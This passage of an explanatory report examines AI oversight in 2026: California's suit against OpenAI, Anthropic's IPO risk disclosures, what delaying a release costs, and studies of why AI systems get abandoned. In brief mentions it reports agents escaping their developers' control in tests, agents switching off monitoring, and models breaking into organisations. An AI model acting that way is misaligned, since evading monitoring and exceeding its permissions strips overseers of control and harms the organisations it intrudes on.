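California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it gained unfairly and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)). OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in tests. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the fine would be only about $200,000 per defendant, although the court could also count misleading statements. OpenAI has far more to fear from an order restricting how it trains and tests models.

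According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. The reply has some merit, since Anthropic's models did break into three organisations, but other companies' failures do not excuse OpenAI's.

The case may also lead developers to publish less unless the law requires it. Much of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including a report that its agents had switched off monitoring, so companies may conclude that candid reports lead to lawsuits.

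California, the plaintiff, also has a lot of money at stake. AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta sued anyway, but a judge or a later attorney general may hesitate to support any remedy that would drive OpenAI away.

In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by November, when four non-profit groups filed the broadest case. They want a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing new models. They quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

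Private groups can sue under the unfair-competition law only if they have lost money or property themselves. The groups in this case say they had to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the case may survive its first test. Winning would be much harder, because judges usually order a company to stop a particular harmful practice, and this judge would have to halt much of an industry, largely over harm that has not happened yet.

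By early December, no court had ruled that OpenAI broke California law. Bonta's case came four months after the attack. The case might make later tests safer, but so far the courts have not punished or delayed anyone.

### What Anthropic told investors

How a company reacts to these pressures depends partly on what a delay would cost it. For years, outsiders had to estimate AI companies' revenue from leaks. Many reports used a "run rate", which scales a few weeks of sales up to a full year. This figure can mislead because customers may not keep spending at the same pace, and because companies choose how to calculate it.

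Anthropic disclosed better figures as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It reported a run rate of $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion from a month earlier, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*. Its actual revenue from July to September was almost $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, so the run rate seems roughly right for a fast-growing company. But two customers provided about a fifth of its revenue. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service (Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026)). OpenAI has not sold shares to the public, so estimates of its revenue still depend mostly on unnamed sources and its own announcements.

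Anthropic planned to raise up to $90.4 billion from the public and business partners, at a valuation of about $1.02 trillion. It had also promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all on computing, with $70.7 billion due by September 2027 (Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026)). The $70.7 billion comes to almost $6 billion a month, and Anthropic must presumably pay most of it whether or not its next model is ready.

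The first of 88 risk factors in Anthropic's offering documents is that its models have acted in ways nobody intended and may do so again. Anthropic warned that it might discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators, and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reported that its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That plan is hard to reconcile with Amodei's September essay, which gave AI's role in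 speeding up its own development as a reason to slow down.

Shareholders would have limited power to make Anthropic hurry. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests with those of the people it affects and with the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic's leaders could therefore delay a model at the shareholders' expense, but the arrangement also makes it hard for outsiders to force a delay the leaders don't want.

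OpenAI was aiming to sell shares in 2027. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Altman called 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to sell them because of concerns about AI safety.

### What a month's delay might cost

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate. Let G be the monthly growth in its run rate, s the share of that growth that depends on the new model, and T the number of months before sales catch up. If the model comes out a month late, the lost revenue is about

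s × G × T / 12

In October G was $10 billion. Suppose half of that growth depends on the new model, and sales take four months to catch up, perhaps because the next model then comes out on time. The run rate would be $5 billion lower for a third of a year, so Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion in revenue.

The estimate depends heavily on the two assumptions. The loss is about $83 million if a tenth of the growth depends on the model and sales catch up in a month, but $10 billion if all of the growth depends on it and catching up takes a year. The formula also leaves out the computing costs Anthropic would save by serving fewer customers and the chance that some customers would leave for good.

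In the delay inequality, $1.7 billion would be the cost of delay, C. If a serious accident would reduce Anthropic's value of $1.02 trillion by a fifth, or $204 billion, a month's delay would pay for itself by cutting the probability of such an accident by about 0.8 percentage points. That is a modest reduction, which suggests that a valuable company can have good financial reasons to wait.

But investors may also punish delay if they take it as a sign that Anthropic is falling behind. Even a 1% drop in its value would cost shareholders about $10 billion, several times the lost revenue. Investors are already nervous about legislation. AI shares fell sharply in the week of the midterm elections because investors expected tougher rules on data centres and related infrastructure.

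### Political money

Political campaigns cost little compared with these sums. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light, national AI rules. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. In December Irreplaceable, which had organised the October walkout, began a campaign costing at least $1 million for a freeze on frontier development.

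Some advocates of AI rules won elections. Wiener won a seat in Congress, and Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and reports that over 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres passed.

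These results do not prove that voters want officials to be able to block frontier models. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of electricity bills and water use. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections, so the Democrats might have won without the issue. The results also do not show that the industry wasted its money, since a fund can influence the winners as well as defeat its opponents.

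The industry's lobbying has worked better for preventing new laws than for passing them. Companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a larger bill. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Congress, however, has still not given any official a dedicated power to block an unsafe model, and continued disagreement among legislators would be enough to keep it that way.

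If Congress does create such a power, the proposed fines may be too small to enforce it. Anthropic takes in $81 billion a year, or about $222 million a day. The FRONTIER Act would fine a company up to $10 million per violation per day for ignoring an emergency order, which is 4.5% of Anthropic's daily revenue. The "kill switch" bill would fine a company up to $20 million a day, or 9%, for ignoring a shutdown order. A company might decide it could afford either fine. The FRONTIER Act also makes wilful violations a crime, which would probably worry executives more than the fine.

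## What studies of many disputed systems found

A single dispute can show how an objection reached someone with the power to stop a release, but researchers have to compare many disputes to learn how often objections succeed. Two 2026 studies made this comparison for AI, building on earlier work on algorithms that governments and companies had abandoned.

### Earlier counts of abandoned systems

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) studied systems that help government officials make decisions or make the decisions for them, for example by looking for benefit fraud or children at risk. They identified 61 systems that public bodies had cancelled or paused in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States, according to Carnegie UK (2022), the foundation that co-published the report. In an interim article for The MJ, a British local government magazine,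 the researchers wrote that the reasons for cancelling varied and overlapped. Some officials cancelled a system because it was less useful than they expected, so a cancellation doesn't always mean that critics stopped the system.

Johnson, Andalibi and Moharana (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, analysed 40 cases and described a typical campaign in six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The phases can repeat. They defined abandonment as a decision to stop designing, developing or using a system because of its actual or potential harms. That definition suits a study of campaigns, but it excludes projects that ended because the money ran out, so the study can't show whether harm or money ends more projects.

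### Forty-three disputes over AI

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after people make a demand. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and added cases from news reports and two earlier studies, one of them by Johnson and colleagues. This gave them 87 candidates. They kept a case only if identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable company or authority, and they stopped adding cases when new ones taught them nothing more, ending with 43.

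One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the checker had found extra evidence, and settled these by discussion.

The researchers sorted the responses of companies and authorities into six kinds. The totals below come from their published codes, and many cases have more than one code.

| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
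| Defending the system as the right choice | 20 | Arkansas officials called a tool that cut disabled people's home care "much more objective" than human assessors |
| Avoiding scrutiny | 16 | Idaho claimed that its formula for setting care budgets was a trade secret |
| Denying responsibility | 15 | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Denying or downplaying harm | 15 | A manager at an American eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
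| Restricting who can object, or where | 9 | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not cover a New York company |
| Conceding a little, or delaying | 5 or 6 | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse workers and carried on meanwhile |

The last total is uncertain because the paper doesn't explain one of its codes for Cruise. In two other cases, the 2023 pause letter and a hunger strike against Anthropic, the developers gave at most a symbolic response.

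Pi and colleagues treat these responses mainly as ways of avoiding accountability, which is sometimes unfair because a developer that defends its system may be right. Health New Zealand dropped a tool that used ethnicity as one factor in deciding who should have surgery first, although a review had found the tool ethically justifiable. The codes record that the objectors won, but not whether their objections were justified.

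The study divides outcomes into four levels, which can also overlap:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relief for the people affected, such as compensation or restored benefits | 7 |
| A change to the system | 21 (16 abandoned, 5 repaired) |
| A wider change in policy, law or services | 15 |
| Little or no change, or no final result yet | 20 |

The 16 abandoned systems make up 37% of the sample, but "abandoned" covers very different results. One of the 16 is Idaho's budget formula. People with disabilities sued over it in 2012, and in a 2017 settlement the state agreed to replace it. In March 2025 a court held the state in contempt for still not having done what it promised.

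### Five factors

Pi and colleagues found five factors that influenced whether a challenge gained or lost momentum. The first is whether people can point to a definite harm and to whoever caused it. This is hard with Workday, whose software screens job applicants for thousands of employers, because Workday says the employers make the decisions. The second is a visible coalition, which can make doing nothing more embarrassing.

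The third is what the organisation would lose by giving way and whether it has an alternative. São Paulo's metro kept its facial recognition system partly because it had already paid for it. The fourth is whether anyone can enforce a decision. Authors who sued Anthropic for using pirated books won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion from the company, which the court could force to pay. European regulators fined Clearview AI nearly €100 million, but it has largely avoided paying because it has no office or assets in the European Union.

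The last factor is how objectors frame the problem. When Idaho refused to reveal its formula, the people suing argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge their budgets, an argument they could make without seeing the formula.

According to the study, strength in one factor can't make up for weakness in another, and the importance of each factor changes over time. Evidence of harm matters most at the start, and enforcement matters most once the objectors have won a promise.

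These explanations are plausible, but Pi and colleagues have not tested them. They derived the factors from the same 43 cases the factors are meant to explain, and they already knew the outcomes of many of those cases. They also did not record which factors were present in each case, so readers cannot check how often challenges failed despite a strong coalition or a cheap alternative.

The researchers suggest that demanding immediate withdrawal may be less effective when the harm has not yet happened and the demand threatens something central to the organisation. The pause letter met both conditions and failed. But some of their own cases show that anticipated harm can be enough to stop or delay a system. New Zealand's government abandoned a plan to predict which children were at risk of abuse, and Apple dropped its photo scanner. Missouri delayed a new formula for deciding who qualified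 for care after legal aid groups and auditors found errors in it. All three could keep doing what they had done before. The threat to the organisation's main business may therefore matter more than whether the harm has happened.

### Project Maven and the exam algorithm

Two of the quickest successes in the sample depended on there being an easy way to withdraw. One was Project Maven, the Pentagon contract under which Google's AI analysed drone footage. Pi and colleagues report that more than 4,000 employees eventually signed the petition against it and that several resigned. Google's contract was due to expire in 2019, so the company could satisfy the protesters by not renewing the contract. It also published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. The study counts Maven as abandoned, although the Pentagon continued the project with other companies after Google left.

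Google employees tried again after May 2021, when Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Hundreds of workers signed letters and demonstrated, but the contract bars the companies from cutting off service because of a boycott. Google had more to lose by leaving Nimbus, and it would have had to break a contract instead of letting one run out. The comparison suggests that employees have a better chance before a company signs a contract or when one is about to end. It doesn't prove that the contract made the difference, because fewer employees objected to Nimbus and Google's interest in military work may have grown.

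In 2020 the pandemic stopped students in England from taking their A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had proposed. The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of them, and state schools suffered most. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust" and "dependable". Students protested and threatened legal action, and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades.

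Each student could see how the algorithm had affected them, everyone knew who was responsible, and the replacement grades already existed. Few opponents of unreleased systems have all these advantages. The students also won the reversal only after Ofqual had published the grades, so their success doesn't show that outsiders can stop a system before release.

### Why organisations abandon AI systems

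Pi and colleagues started with disputes, whereas *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) covers AI systems that organisations had abandoned or decided not to build, whatever the reason. Chappidi and Singh drew up six categories of reasons from academic papers, news and industry reports: ethical concerns, feedback from stakeholders, technical problems in development, internal politics and priorities, lack of resources, and legal concerns.

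Chappidi and Singh then looked for real cases in the AIAAIC Repository, another public database of AI incidents and controversies. In October 2025 it had 2,109 entries, of which 143 used words such as "suspension" or "withdrawal" to describe the organisation's response. After reading these, they kept 91 cases of abandonment. They also surveyed people who develop or manage AI systems, recruiting them through professional networks. The 28 who qualified described 12 abandoned systems.

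The table shows how many systems were abandoned for each kind of reason. Where the paper gives two slightly different counts, the table includes both.

| Reason | Incident database (91 systems) | Survey (12 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 45 or 48 | 5 or 6 |
| Legal concerns | 37 or 38 | 1 or 2 |
| Technical problems | 23 or 26 | 11 or 12 |
| Lack of resources | 4 | 6 |
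| Internal politics and priorities | 3 or 10 | 7 or 8 |

Outside criticism contributed to about half of the publicly reported cases, usually alongside another reason, but "stakeholder feedback" is a broad category. In the database cases it includes angry users, civil rights groups, journalists and think tanks, and the paper gives no separate figure for technical experts. In the survey it includes advice that the organisation itself asked for. Only one of the 12 survey cases mentions how outside experts might react, and that team stopped partly because it expected academics to object.

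The two groups also differ in timing. Organisations had already deployed 77 of the 91 systems in the database (85%), while at least nine of the 12 in the survey ended before deployment. One team wanted to identify fishing vessels at high risk of labour abuses, but it could not get reliable data on which vessels had offended, and the people it consulted advised against building the system. Another gave up on its own language model partly because buying one was easier.

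Technical problems and money may be what stop systems before release, and ethics and public criticism what stop them afterwards. The comparison can't establish this, because the evidence on the two groups comes from different kinds of sources. Employees know about budget decisions, while journalists hear about discrimination more easily. When Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model that critics said spread misinformation, the university's spokesperson cited the cost of running it. Comparing the 77 deployed systems in the database with the 14 that ended earlier would be a better test, but the paper doesn't give the reasons for each group separately.

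Stakeholder feedback played a part in about half of the database cases and in five or six of the 12 survey cases, so the apparent difference is small. If the 12 were a random sample, five out of 12 would be compatible with a true share between about 15% and 72%.

Practitioners in the survey also described five systems that should have been abandoned but weren't. One practitioner had warned a client that a language model might invent details when it read leases, but the client wanted to try AI first. Stakeholder feedback was a reason to stop in two of the five cases, about the same proportion as among the abandoned systems. Five cases are far too few to show that feedback makes no difference, but a larger survey that included such cases could test whether it does.

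### What the samples leave out

Neither research team claims that its sample represents all AI systems. Pi and colleagues looked for disputes that had left a public record, and Chappidi and Singh's database mostly contains systems that had already caused controversy. The 43 cases omit even the famous dispute over Amazon's sales of facial recognition to American police, which ended in the moratorium of 2020.

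How successful objectors appear also depends partly on how many cases the researchers took from each source. Fourteen of Pi and colleagues' case summaries cite Johnson and colleagues' earlier study of abandonment, and eight of those 14 systems were abandoned (57%). Eight of the other 29 were abandoned (28%), which brings the overall rate to 37%.

News coverage can distort the success rate even more. Suppose outsiders object to 200 planned releases and stop 20, a success rate of 10%. If journalists report 16 of the 20 successes but only 24 of the 180 failures, a researcher who relies on the news will find 16 successes in 40 cases, or 40%. Plans that developers drop before announcing them have the opposite effect. No database lists them, so the success rate looks lower than it is.

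Chappidi and Singh's 91 cases make up about 4% of the database, but that figure is not a success rate either, because many of the other entries describe incidents in which nobody asked for the system to end. The study also excluded systems that organisations later brought back, such as Uber's self-driving cars, which the company suspended in Tempe, Arizona, but continued to run in Pittsburgh. That is sensible in a study of abandonment, but it means a release that objectors delayed by a year would not count.

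Jatinder Singh co-wrote both 2026 studies, so their shared finding that organisations weigh costs and alternatives is weaker evidence than the same finding from two unconnected teams would be.

### How to measure a success rate

To measure how often objections work before release, researchers would need to list planned releases before they knew the results. They could include every application made to a regulator over several years, or every product that a group of companies announced with a launch date in that time. For each one, they would record the planned release date, any earlier objection and who made it. After a fixed period, they would check whether the developer had released the system on time, late, with restrictions or not at all.

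A loose measure of success is the share of opposed releases that came out late, restricted or not at all. But some of those projects would have run into trouble anyway. Chappidi and Singh cite a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that companies would abandon 30% of generative AI projects after an initial trial by the end of 2025. If opposed and unopposed projects both fail 30% of the time, the objections probably achieved nothing. Researchers should therefore compare opposed releases with unopposed ones that have similar risks, similar consequences of delay and the same kind of veto holder. Otherwise objectors might look effective only because they chose weak projects.

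A study would need a fairly large number of releases to distinguish an effect of objections from chance. Suppose 25 of 100 opposed releases are late, restricted or cancelled, compared with 15 of 100 unopposed ones. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95% margin of error is about 11 points, so the objections may have had no effect. With 400 releases in each group and the same percentages, the margin is between five and six points, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

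Some public records could supply such a list. San Francisco's 2019 law against facial recognition also required city agencies to get public approval for any new surveillance tool, so the city's records should include proposals that nobody opposed. The records will be less complete after March 2024, when voters let the police adopt a tool first and ask for approval within a year.

Frontier models are much harder to study this way. Developers release too few of them each year, and open letters often address every developer at once, which leaves no unopposed models for comparison.
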